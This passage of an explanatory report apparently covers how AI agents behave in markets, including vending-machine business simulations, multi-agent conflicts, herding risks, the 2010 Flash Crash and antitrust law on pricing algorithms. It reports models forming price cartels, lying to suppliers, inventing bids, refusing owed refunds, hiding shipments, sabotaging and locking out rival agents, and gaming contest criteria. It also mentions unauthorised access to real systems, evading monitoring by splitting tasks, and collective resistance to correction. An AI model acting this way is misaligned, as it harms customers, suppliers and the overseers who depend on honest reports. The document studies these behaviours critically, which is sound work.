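Almost all the results so far come from simulations. The main exception is a study of German petrol stations by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024), which looked at places where two stations compete locally. Lee reports that profit margins rose after both stations had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. This is what one would expect if the programs had learned to keep prices up together, since a threat to punish price cuts only works if the rival responds to it. A general rise in fuel margins is a less likely explanation, because it should also have raised margins where only one station had adopted the software. However, margins alone can't show what strategy the programs used.

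Lee cites other field studies with similar findings. Musolff found repricing patterns on Amazon that are consistent with tacit collusion. Brown and MacKay found that prices rose for all sellers when only some of them adopted faster pricing technology. That result is slightly at odds with the petrol station findings, where adoption by one side made no difference, and it suggests that software can raise prices in more than one way.

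None of these studies is about language models. Delta Air Lines has announced that generative AI helps set some of its domestic fares, but Keppo and colleagues say such uses are too recent to have produced large-scale public data. So far, all the evidence that language-model sellers overcharge comes from artificial markets. Nearly all of these markets closely resemble Calvano's, with a few sellers and a fixed demand formula.

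There is even less evidence about trading agents. Reinforcement learning has reached real exchanges, including an order type that the US Securities and Exchange Commission approved for Nasdaq, but Goldstein notes that researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms. Goldstein still thinks that simulations are quite credible, because an algorithm, unlike a human volunteer, isn't affected by knowing that it is in a laboratory. But differences between the simulation and the real market are a bigger source of error. The traffic signals in *Sim2Signal* had no awareness of their setting either, and they performed worse when moved to a different simulator. In a real market, traders have different software and different information, and some of them are people. According to Goldstein's slides for the same forum, early theoretical work suggests that people may keep an advantage over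 trading algorithms in many cases.

Economists could reuse the petrol study's design if firms had to disclose when they handed pricing to a language model, and which model they used. They could then compare margins before and after the change, both in places where only one competitor had switched and in places where all of them had.

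## Language-model agents given competing goals

The sellers in most of the pricing experiments could do little except set a price. An agent that runs a whole business can also lie to a supplier, refuse a customer a refund or strike a deal with a competitor. Developers train general-purpose language models, unlike the Q-learners, to be helpful and honest. Several experiments in 2026 tested how much of this behaviour remains when the agents' goals compete.

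### Running a vending machine for a year

The best-known test comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco company. In the original version, *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), each model ran a simulated vending machine on its own. The main problem was that models failed to stay on track. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini usually made a profit, but every model had some runs in which it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or went off on long digressions from which it rarely recovered.

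The current version is Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, in which a model gets $500 to run a vending machine for one simulated year. It looks for suppliers online, bargains with them by email, stocks the machine, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee. Some suppliers try to cheat it, others go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Andon Labs instructs the model to maximise profits and its bank balance, and tells it that only the balance at the end of the year will count.

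In Vending-Bench Arena, several models each run a vending machine at the same location. They can email each other, trade goods and send each other money, but each is scored on its own balance, so the setting is mixed-motive. They can also report a rival for unfair behaviour. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, the agents in the July 2026 games knew that their rivals were AI programs, but not which model was which, because they had human pseudonyms.

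Several models formed cartels in the arena, even though cartels should, in theory, be hard to sustain there. Customers almost always buy the cheapest option, so a seller that undercuts the others gains sales at once. Everybody also knows when the year ends, so the threat of later punishment deters less as the last day approaches.

### What successive models did

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, set a record in the solo version with an average of $8,018. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reports that the model falsely told a customer it had processed a refund, deceived suppliers about its purchase history and tried to coordinate prices with competitors. Andon Labs reported that Opus 4.6, its successor Opus 4.7 and the more powerful Mythos Preview formed price cartels. It also found these models using control over a competitor's supplies to dictate that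 competitor's prices.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) reported none of the earlier deception and less price-fixing, but also lower earnings. In one run, the model considered whether a rival might report it, decided that the rules didn't forbid coordination, and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It also frequently threatened a price war against sellers that undercut an agreed price. In the arena, it lost to both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7.

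When Opus 4.8 rejected an unethical option, it seemed to do so to avoid the consequences. In one run, it described collusion as "risky and probably against the rules". The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written about ethics and integrity instead. If these stated reasons are the real ones, Opus 4.8's restraint depends on how likely it thinks punishment is, as the sceptics would expect.

Claude Fable 5 followed in June. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five arena games in which Fable 5 was the only model that proposed collusion. Opus 4.8 accepted such offers and GPT-5.5 never did, but Fable 5 still finished behind both. In other business simulations that Andon Labs runs internally, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to forming cartels, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about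 one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which explains only part of the gap.

Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered proposing it under the name of market stabilisation. It refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it. The company speculates that the model avoids misconduct that is easy to detect rather than the most harmful kind, but warns against reading too much into one test.

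Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5 on 24 July as its "most aligned model" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5, its fourth model in two months*). Andon Labs tested it against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in a simulated vending competition. The models began coordinating prices once they learned that they would be competing, according to *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Over the whole test, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, while one rival broke two and the other broke one.

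It is less clear whom the broken truces harmed. If they were agreements to keep prices up, like the one GPT-5.6 Sol proposed, customers were better off when somebody broke them. The count shows that a rival could not rely on Opus 5 to keep an agreement, which matters if the next one is about something useful, such as sharing a delivery. Opus 5 also invented supplier bids and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds, and neither helped customers.

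### Solo and arena balances

Some press reports confused the two versions of the test. Opus 5's figure of $11,182 comes from the solo runs, in which it had no rivals. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* gave it as the model's average in competition and said the model reached it while breaking agreements with rivals. Vending Times also presented the figure as a competitive result.

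| Model | Average balance alone | Balance in the arena |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | $9,619 | about $7,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | $11,182 | about $7,000 |
| GPT-6 Sol (September) | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Grok 4.7 (September) | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September) | $9,235 | $8,094 |

Kimi K3 finished the July arena round with about $3,200. The July and September figures come from games against different rivals, so only figures from the same month can be compared. Same-month figures show that Opus 5, which broke the most truces, came second. The mistake in the press therefore made betrayal look more profitable than it was.

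### No cartels, but plenty of lies

The September results, in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), reversed part of this pattern. Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its arena games. In four games against each other, Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 formed none. A cartel needs willing partners, so a model can appear restrained only because its rivals won't collude. But Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time, which suggests that the model itself had changed.

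All three models lied to suppliers. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context when it wrote, or if its reasoning showed that it had deliberately made the number up. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but told another supplier that it was paying $1.00. The new supplier matched the invented price, which cut the cost by about a quarter. Sellers can see each other's prices, but a supplier can seldom check what a customer pays elsewhere, so q in the fine calculation is close to zero for this kind of lie.

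The models also profited from mistakes. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that its suppliers had failed to charge for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide duplicate shipments. It also lied to rivals and suppliers and refused most refunds. Opus 5.5 refused refunds too. All three would have passed an inspection that checked only for collusion.

### Did particular training cause the misconduct?

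Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report published with Opus 4.8, gives a partial explanation. Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in standing up to adversarial agents. It found that this training "inadvertently contributed" to dishonesty and other misaligned behaviour, and removed it for Opus 4.8. The new model did not show the same misconduct, but it fell for more scams and negotiated worse deals.

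The explanation concerns only the solo test, where there is nobody to form a cartel with. Andon Labs reported on the same day that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices in the arena, so Anderson, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, is right that the lying disappeared but wrong that the cartels did too. Anthropic also changed other things between the two models, so comparing them can't show how much of the change in behaviour was due to this training.

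Opus 4.8 was much worse at business than Opus 4.7. According to Andon Labs, it sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, and in one run it paid over $9,000 for a "membership". Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the price Opus 4.8 accepted. But some of the poor performance probably had another cause, because Opus 4.8 did much better with less reasoning. Andon Labs suspects that long reasoning filled its working memory and made it forget things.

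Results from OpenAI's models suggest that honesty doesn't always cost this much. If it did, owners would have a strong reason to prefer dishonest agents. GPT-6 Astra had the highest solo balance in Andon Labs' September comparison, at $15,515, and Andon Labs never found it lying. Astra may simply be a more capable model, so its result doesn't show that honesty helped it, only that a model can bargain well without inventing quotes.

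Anthropic said it was working on training that would improve business skills while keeping the model ethical. Less than two weeks later, Andon Labs reported that Fable 5 had lied and taken part in cartels. Whatever the cause, leaving one kind of training out of one model had not solved the problem in later models.

### Three agents with incompatible tasks

Agents can also end up in conflict without anyone telling them to compete. In August, Anthropic described an experiment inspired by behaviour it had seen in real use. The researchers told three copies of the same model to rewrite the same program on a shared server, each in a different programming language, so at most one could finish. None knew at first that the others existed. The researchers watched them for four hours and repeated this 120 times with each model.

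All the models soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage one another's work and protect their own, sometimes under disguise. The researchers sorted the outcomes into four groups:

- **Force:** one agent shut the others out.
- **Passivity:** all but one gave up.
- **Truce:** all of them agreed on a way to end the conflict.
- **Not settled:** the conflict was still going on when time ran out.

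With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs were settled by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs (about 118 of 120) ended in a truce. In many of the successful runs, agents worked out that their rivals had conflicting instructions and no hostile intent. They apologised, undid what they had done to each other and asked for a human to step in.

The 98% figure describes only how the runs ended. Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview often locked the other agents out first and made peace afterwards. Most runs with the Mythos models and Opus 4.8 settled within two hours, but two hours of sabotage could do serious damage on a server customers depend on. The researchers concluded that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating and can take forceful action sooner.

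Some of the truces also may not have served the agents' users. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a contest to see which language gave the fastest program. The agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the others gave up their tasks. This was much better than continuing to fight, but the losing agents let a contest settle what their users should have decided. An agent acting for a business could give away something valuable in the same way.

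The experiment gives the optimists some support, because these models had conflicting instructions and usually stopped fighting without fines or an outside authority. But each agent was dealing with copies of itself, and Anthropic had not told any of them to maximise profit. Settling with a rival can also be harmful, as when Anthropic's pricing agents agreed on minimum prices. When agents could not communicate, as in the company's test with a shared job queue, they swamped the system.

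### Does simulated conduct predict real conduct?

Some critics object that the vending test's instructions encourage ruthlessness, citing one to do whatever it takes to maximise the balance. The pricing experiments showed that the wording of instructions can affect behaviour, but it can't fully explain the results here, because other models with the same goal behaved differently. GPT-5.5 turned down every cartel, and the prices it quoted to suppliers were real.

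An instruction to maximise profit is also close to what many owners would write. Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues (2026) point out in *Claude Coke* that anyone can now set up an agent with a one-line goal. They simulated an economy of small, agent-run businesses, many of which went bankrupt. Financial pressure changed which tools the agents chose and how often, and the options open to a struggling agent were often harmful. The researchers repeated the tests in December with 16 newer models. These were also simulations, but they suggest that an owner might see an agent behave well while the business was making money and worse once it began to fail.

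Nothing real is at stake in a simulated shop, so a model that cheats there may be treating the test as a game. People who would never cheat a supplier still bluff at poker, where bluffing is acceptable. In one run, Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation.

This defence works only if the model can tell games from real business. According to Anthropic's system card, the UK AI Security Institute found that Opus 4.8 distinguished real usage data from synthetic copies of the same tasks with 79% accuracy. That leaves about one mistake in five, and a model that mistook real customers for simulated ones might refuse them refunds without judging it wrong. Tests can also affect real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations'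 systems.

A model that knows it is being tested may behave better than usual if it expects a grader to check its honesty, or worse if it thinks it is playing a game. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed Opus 4.8's internal representations of being in a test, its behaviour changed only modestly. This makes it less likely that awareness fully explains the results, but they did not try this in the vending business, where Andon Labs found that the model often knew it was in a simulation.

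The server experiment may be more realistic. It ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, where Opus 4.8 had more trouble recognising tests that included material from real sessions. The experiment used invented tasks but was inspired by real behaviour.

There is little evidence from real shops, and it is out of date. Futurism describes an earlier project in which one AI agent ran a kiosk in a newspaper's offices while another acted as its chief executive. The business started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. Those agents were too incompetent to show much about how a skilled agent would treat its suppliers.

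Agents' behaviour also varies between simulations. Axios' *Anthropic releases new model, Opus 4.8* (2026) mentions a study of simulated towns in which Claude's agents were the least likely to commit crimes. This is consistent with the vending results, because agents in a town have other things to do besides maximise one bank balance. Good or bad behaviour in one setting is therefore weak evidence of a model's general character.

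The most useful evidence would come from giving the same model the same instructions in a simulated shop and a real one, then comparing what it told suppliers and customers. Andon Labs could do this well, since it runs real vending machines and used that experience to design Vending-Bench 2. Until someone makes the comparison, the simulated results justify checking an agent's emails and refunds, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often an agent would cheat in a real shop.

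### Trusting a model that keeps changing

An owner who chose Opus 4.8 in May because it did not lie to suppliers, then upgraded to Opus 5 in July, would have got an agent that invented supplier bids and formed cartels. After another upgrade in September, the agent would have stopped forming cartels but would still have lied. Andon Labs had cited OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra as models that scored well without misconduct, but the later GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers.

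A version's record of good behaviour is therefore a much better guide to that version than to the next one, even from the same company. This weakens the optimists' hope that reputation will keep agents honest. Partners who judge an agent by what "Claude" or "GPT" did last month may be judging a different program. An owner can keep using a version that has done well, but only until its developer withdraws it.

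Owners still need to test each version despite the developers' general safety measures. Anthropic based its praise of Opus 5 on its own tests, which cover many kinds of behaviour, and a model can improve on average while getting worse at the job its owner needs. Testing a model on that job is fairly cheap. A simulated year cost $104 in fees with GPT-6 Sol, $476 with Opus 5.5 and $810 with Astra, so six solo runs cost roughly $600 to $4,900.

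A few runs can miss rare behaviour, though. Suppose a model joins a cartel in one arena game out of ten. Andon Labs played four games in September, and the chance of seeing no cartel in that many is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. An owner would need 29 games for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and would have to repeat them after every upgrade.

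## Can many similar agents fail at the same time?

An owner who runs a model through 29 test games learns roughly how often one copy misbehaves. When thousands of owners run the same version, it also matters whether the copies misbehave at the same time. A shared system that copes with a few errors at a time may fail when many agents make the same error at once, even if none of them gains from it or intends harm.

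Suppose 100 agents each make mistakes in 1% of their decisions, and the system can cope with up to nine mistakes at once. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that ten or more agents make one at the same time is about 1 in 13 million. If all 100 are copies that receive the same input and respond in the same way, they all make mistakes together 1% of the time. Each agent's error rate is the same in both cases, so testing the agents one by one would show no difference. But if each agent makes one decision a minute, the independent agents would overload the system about once in 25 years, while the copies would overload it about once every 100 minutes.

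Real groups lie in between. The table divides the 100 agents equally among several models. It assumes that copies of one model always err together and that different models err independently.

| Models in use | 10 or more agents err | 50 or more err | All 100 err |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 2% | 2% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1 in 41 million | practically never |
| 100 | 1 in 13 million | practically never | practically never |

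Switching from one model to two makes a total failure much rarer but doubles the chance of losing half the agents. With ten models, at least one group of ten agents fails in almost 10% of rounds. A mixture of models therefore helps a system that can keep running after losing ten agents, but harms one that can't. The table probably overstates the benefit of diversity, because models trained on similar data may share weaknesses.

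### Agents that make the same choice

In its August 2026 study, Anthropic found that copies of a model behave alike even when they have a huge range of options. When 30 agents started work on a computer game at the same moment, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. In another test, each agent in a group had to create something impressive, and over half built either a ray tracer (a program that draws images by simulating light) or a compiler that can compile itself. Although the agents could talk to one another, those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

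The shared job queue shows how this can bring down a system. Agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They quickly set up background programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, or one for every 20,500 requests. Many of the requests were presumably repeats, so the ratio exaggerates how much work went undone.

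Similarity may not be the whole explanation. If agents get more slots by asking more often, flooding the queue is also a social dilemma, and a mixed group could have ended up doing the same. Similarity makes the flooding happen faster, because no agent holds back while the others learn that asking more often works.

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, even though they could talk, which sharply reduced their rewards. Similarity could in principle support cooperation instead. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent whose partner always matches its move can get only 3, if both cooperate, or 1, if both defect. However, telling models how similar their partners were did not reliably increase cooperation in the experiments on new settings.

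Anthropic reports the result without scores, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is. The company expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude. It still expects them to behave much more alike than people would in the same situation.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Fast automated reactions have already made one large market fail. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indices, already down more than 4% from the day before, fell another 5% to 6% within minutes and rebounded almost as quickly. Staff of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), released their findings that September, as the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* records. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) includes an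 edited summary, which gives this sequence:

- **2:32 pm:** A mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Worries about European debt had already unsettled the market, and offers to buy E-Minis had fallen by 55% since the morning. The company's program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.
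- **2:41 to 2:44:** High-frequency traders, firms whose software buys and sells very rapidly, had bought about 3,300 contracts. They now sold about 2,000 of them. As trading volume rose, the mutual fund's program sold faster, and the price fell by about 3% in four minutes.
- **2:45:13 to 2:45:27:** The high-frequency traders bought and resold over 27,000 contracts, largely among themselves, but added only about 200 to their holdings. The price fell another 1.7%.
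- **2:45:28:** The exchange's software stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and then began to recover.

The mutual fund's program treated high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales. But if two traders pass the same 100 contracts back and forth ten times, volume rises by 1,000 without any new buyer, and the program would sell another 90. The program sold the first 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes. On an earlier occasion, when the company had combined manual trading with programs that considered price and time, selling the first 75,000 took more than five hours.

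Duffy (2010), in testimony to the US Senate, said that the pause followed a fall of 12.75 points, or more than 1%, in about half a second. The pause worked even though the program that had been selling kept running. That program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and sold the other 40,000 in roughly the next six minutes, while prices were rising. The sale alone therefore can't explain the crash. The sale did so much damage because buyers were scarce. Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, likewise concluded in *Crash Cart* that there was no single culprit.

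The pause came too late to prevent trouble in individual shares. Many firms had programmed their systems to stop trading after extreme price moves, a sensible precaution for each firm. That afternoon, many of these systems stopped at about the same time, and a significant number of firms withdrew from the market completely. Some of the remaining orders could be filled only at placeholder quotes, which nobody expects to use, and shares changed hands for as little as a penny or as much as $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled over 20,000 trades made within 20 minutes at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels.

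The exchange's pause stopped buyers and sellers at the same time, but the firms' separate pauses removed buyers while sell orders kept arriving. The trading programs had different owners and designs, and none was a language model. The crash is good evidence that fast reactions to the same signals can break a market, but we can't tell from it how much worse a crash would be if the traders shared a model.

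### What financial authorities know

The Bank of England warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) that more advanced AI trading could lead firms to take increasingly similar positions and act alike in a crisis. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, said in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (October 2025) that similar models and data could amplify herding, but that there was "still little empirical evidence" of AI-driven correlations affecting markets.

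That is only mildly reassuring, because hardly anyone measures them. Of the 28 authorities that answered the Board's survey, only a few collected data on market correlations, and there is no direct measure of how trading models interact. The Board suggests counting how many institutions use each popular model. It also cites a study that linked ChatGPT outages to changes in trading volume and price swings. This suggests that many investors already depend on the same service, but it isn't evidence that the service makes them trade in the same direction.

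The main reason not to be alarmed is that financial firms have mostly kept advanced AI away from important decisions. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) reports little evidence of firms using it in core trading, partly because they thought its unpredictability outweighed the gains. The committee expected the risks to grow, possibly fast. It also noted that a firm deciding whether to use agents might ignore the harm to everyone else if the market became more prone to sharp movements.

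Breeden (2026), a member of that committee, said in a June speech, *Agents of change*, that agents responding in the same way to the same triggers could amplify volatility. That month the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, announced *Project Logos* (2026). The project uses language-model agents as portfolio managers in a simulated market. According to Breeden, the project's partners want to know which features of the agents' design cause herding.

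Some evidence suggests that such agents could make markets calmer. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) describes experiments in which language models kept prices close to an asset's true value and showed only a weak tendency to form bubbles. They also varied less in strategy than human traders did. But agents that never copy each other can still make the same trades at the same time if they interpret news in the same way. Their agreement keeps prices steady while their shared judgement is right, but these experiments don't settle what would happen if it were wrong.

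### Safe agents in an unsafe group

The firms that paused trading in 2010 were each being careful, but together they made the market more dangerous. Anderson claims more generally that a group of AI agents may lack the safety properties of its members and may have dangerous abilities that none of them has alone.

In the simplest case, the agents cause a failure together even though none of them misbehaves. Suppose a server can handle 500 requests a second, and a safety test confirms that an agent never sends more than 10 a second. A hundred agents that each passed the test can together send 1,000 a second and overload the server.

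Several of Anderson's examples involve more than overload. In a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a hacking group evaded Anthropic's monitoring by splitting its work into harmless-looking tasks and giving them to separate Claude agents. Makins and colleagues, whom Anderson cites, show that checking each agent's activity separately fails against this method. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond show that agents that each accept correction from people can resist it as a group. Shen and colleagues found that organisations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than the same model on its own.

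Misbehaviour can also spread, so that one agent's error makes errors by others more likely. Their errors are then not independent, for a different reason from the one in the table. During the break-in at Hugging Face, one of OpenAI's agents reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing so, though it isn't clear how strong this influence was. Anderson points out that agents probably found the hidden message board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, and that OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for these tests.

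Competent agents can also make poor decisions as a group. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while the decisive facts were divided among them. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups of Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of 400 trials, and groups of the other models in 17% to 36%. The groups often failed to bring out what individual members knew or gave it too little weight.

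Together, these cases strongly support testing agents in groups, though the size of the effect in everyday use is unknown. According to Anderson, developers' safety reports include very few such tests.

### Trading agents on the electricity grid

Herding could do physical damage on an electricity grid, where supply has to match demand at every moment. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, a December study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, imagine a grid on which software trades power for homes, suppliers and network operators. In one scenario, several trading programs read a favourable forecast about renewable energy as a reason to buy. The price rises slightly, programs that follow trends buy too, and the trade press reports the increase. Other programs then treat the report as new information, although it only describes the effect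 of earlier purchases. The price loses touch with the cost of generating power until an outage or a wave of selling brings it down. (A forecast of plentiful power would normally make it cheaper, but the loop can run in either direction.)

In another scenario, competing suppliers use pricing software from the same vendor, which leads them all to charge more. Darius and colleagues think this could combine with herding to make prices even less stable. They don't expect a mix of programs to solve the problem, because different strategies can also interact in ways that swing the market between bubbles and collapses.

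Nobody has observed any of this on a grid run by AI agents. Darius and his co-authors acknowledge that mature trading programs might stop following a trend before it became unmanageable. They also cite evidence of herding in energy markets during crises such as the COVID-19 pandemic, but that evidence doesn't isolate the effect of AI. The scenarios are most useful as a list of things to test before a grid operator lets such programs trade freely.

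### Different models, rate limits and halts

Using different models reduces the risk of total failure, and in some of the pricing experiments it also weakened collusion. But it can make coordination harder, as it did for the two driving agents that had learned to pull over to opposite sides for an ambulance. Variety is also hard to achieve, because choosing a model is another social dilemma. If one model is clearly the best, each owner will want it, and an owner who picks another for the sake of variety gets a worse model while everyone shares the benefit.

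Variety is easier to arrange between an agent and its monitor, because one owner usually chooses both. Suppose an agent makes a dangerous error in one of every 100 decisions, and its monitor catches nine in ten of those errors. An error then gets through in one of every 1,000 decisions. If the monitor is a copy of the agent with the same blind spot, the rate could be close to one in 100. Anderson therefore recommends using a monitor from a different family of models.

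Rate limits directly reduce overload, whatever its cause. If each program in the job-queue experiment had sent one request a second instead of 30, the 2.4 million requests would have fallen to 80,000. A limit per agent is not enough, because an owner can start more agents. The operator has to limit each owner's total and keep the combined total within what the system can handle. Giving every job a numbered place in the queue would be better still, because agents would then gain nothing by asking again. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents could agree on such rules, but says its success would depend on the agents' instructions and motivations.

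Random delays help when the problem is that many agents act at the same time. Suppose 100,000 home batteries run the same software and all start charging at 5 kilowatts when the price of power drops below a set level. Demand jumps by 500 megawatts at once. If each battery instead waits a random time of up to 30 minutes, demand rises by about 17 megawatts a minute, which gives power stations time to respond. The owners lose very little by waiting, but for traders even a one-second delay can be expensive.

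Trading halts have the best record in practice. After the 2010 crash, US regulators introduced a trial rule that stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved by 10% in the previous five. The halt applied to all US markets at once, which avoids the uneven withdrawal that did so much harm during the crash. Breeden has raised the possibility of similar market-wide brakes, or kill switches, for faulty AI models.

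A trading halt works only if conditions change while it lasts. In 2010, selling pressure eased and buyers returned within five seconds. If most traders were copies of one model with the same information, they might all keep selling when the market reopened, and the halt would have to last long enough for people to step in. Other systems have to keep running while their agents are switched off. A traffic signal can fall back on a fixed timetable, but an electricity grid still has to keep supply and demand in balance.

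## Who may deploy such agents, and who answers for the harm

Rate limits, trading halts and group tests cost money, and the owner who pays for them often gets only a small share of the benefit. Some authority therefore has to require them, and somebody has to compensate the victims when these safeguards fail. The law already settles the simpler cases. Courts generally treat an agent as its owner's tool, so a firm can't escape a fine by pointing out that its software made the decision. It is harder to say who is responsible when the owners never agreed to anything, or when no single agent caused the harm.

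### Is collusion without an agreement illegal?

Tacit collusion, in which competitors keep prices high without agreeing to do so, is usually legal. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, so a collusion case under it requires evidence that competitors reached an agreement. In *Brooke Group* (1993), the US Supreme Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful". EU law is somewhat broader because it also covers "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate without a formal agreement. In both the US and the EU, however, firms may watch each other's public prices and respond to them.

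This is reasonable because an agreement is a definite act that a firm can avoid and a court can forbid, whereas a high price is much harder to forbid. In the earlier example with two sellers, a court would have to work out that the competitive price was 4 rather than 5.5, which depends on costs and on how customers respond. It would then have to set the price itself or order the sellers to ignore prices they can see.

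The drawback is that sellers who collude tacitly pay nothing in court. In that example, charging 5.5 raises the sellers' joint profit by 4.50 a day and overcharges customers by 13.50. If customers could recover the overcharge with probability q, colluding would become unprofitable once 13.50q exceeded 4.50, or q exceeded one third. US law lets victims of antitrust violations claim three times their loss, which lowers that threshold to one ninth. But if there is no agreement to prove, q is close to zero, and tripling the damages makes almost no difference.

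European authorities have made it harder for firms to avoid liability for their pricing software. In its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, the European Commission compares a pricing algorithm to an employee working under the firm's direction, so the firm is liable for what the algorithm does. In *Eturas* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice considered a booking system shared by Lithuanian travel agencies. The system's operator had sent the agencies a message about capping discounts at 3%. The court held that judges may presume that an agency that knew of the message took part in the collusion, unless it distanced itself. Agencies could therefore break the law without contacting each other. But *Eturas* depended on a common operator and a message, and separately owned agents can coordinate without either by watching public prices.

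Germany has gone furthest towards covering such agents. Since 2023, its competition authority has been able to impose remedies on a market with a serious and lasting failure of competition, without proving that any firm broke the law. It must first complete an inquiry into the sector, so customers may overpay for a long time before it can impose a remedy.

### What the RealPage case changed

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. Renters began suing it and about 50 of the largest US apartment owners and operators in late 2022 (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The federal government sued in August 2024, alleging that competing landlords gave RealPage confidential data on rents and leases, which the software used to recommend rents to all of them. The case fit existing law fairly well because every landlord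 had a contract with RealPage and had given it data under that contract.

In November 2025, the US Justice Department announced a proposed settlement. Under its main terms:

- The software may not use competitors' nonpublic data when it works out a rent.
- RealPage may train its models on nonpublic data only if the data is at least 12 months old.
- The models may not estimate local effects for any area smaller than a state.
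- RealPage must remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or aligned competitors' prices.
- A monitor appointed by the court checks that RealPage complies.

RealPage paid no damages under this deal and admitted no wrongdoing, Newsday reported. The terms last seven years, or four if the Justice Department decides it no longer needs to supervise the company, according to Reed Smith's *Algorithmic pricing under pressure*. In a July court filing, the Justice Department (2026) refers to the judgment as already entered.

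The settlement mainly makes it harder for landlords to notice when a competitor cuts its rent. In the two-seller example, noticing only one cut in four raises the patience threshold from 0.5 to 0.8. That would stop impatient sellers from colluding, but sellers with a δ of 0.95 could still do so if they noticed slightly more than one cut in twenty. Landlords can also still see advertised rents.

Lawyers and campaigners both noticed this gap. Taft's *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing* tells landlords that they can continue mostly as before. A critic quoted by Common Dreams objected, "Fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing!" The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) records that the parties settled without a trial or a ruling on any question of law, so it remains unknown whether a court would agree with the critic. The case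 changed what one company's software may do but set no precedent for other companies.

The renters' own lawsuits had a larger financial effect. In October 2026, a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million. Several states argue that the federal deal does not end their claims, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. The District of Columbia is also suing, but a judge has cancelled the March 2027 trial date, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

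### California and New York

California's law on pricing algorithms, AB 325, took effect in January 2026 and applies to every kind of market. It defines a common pricing algorithm as "any methodology" that two or more persons use and that relies on competitor data to influence a price, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Algorithmic Accountability*. Firms may not use or distribute one as part of an agreement to restrain trade. They also may not coerce anyone into adopting its recommendations, even without such an agreement. The law has no exception for tools that use only public data (Alston & Bird, 2025).

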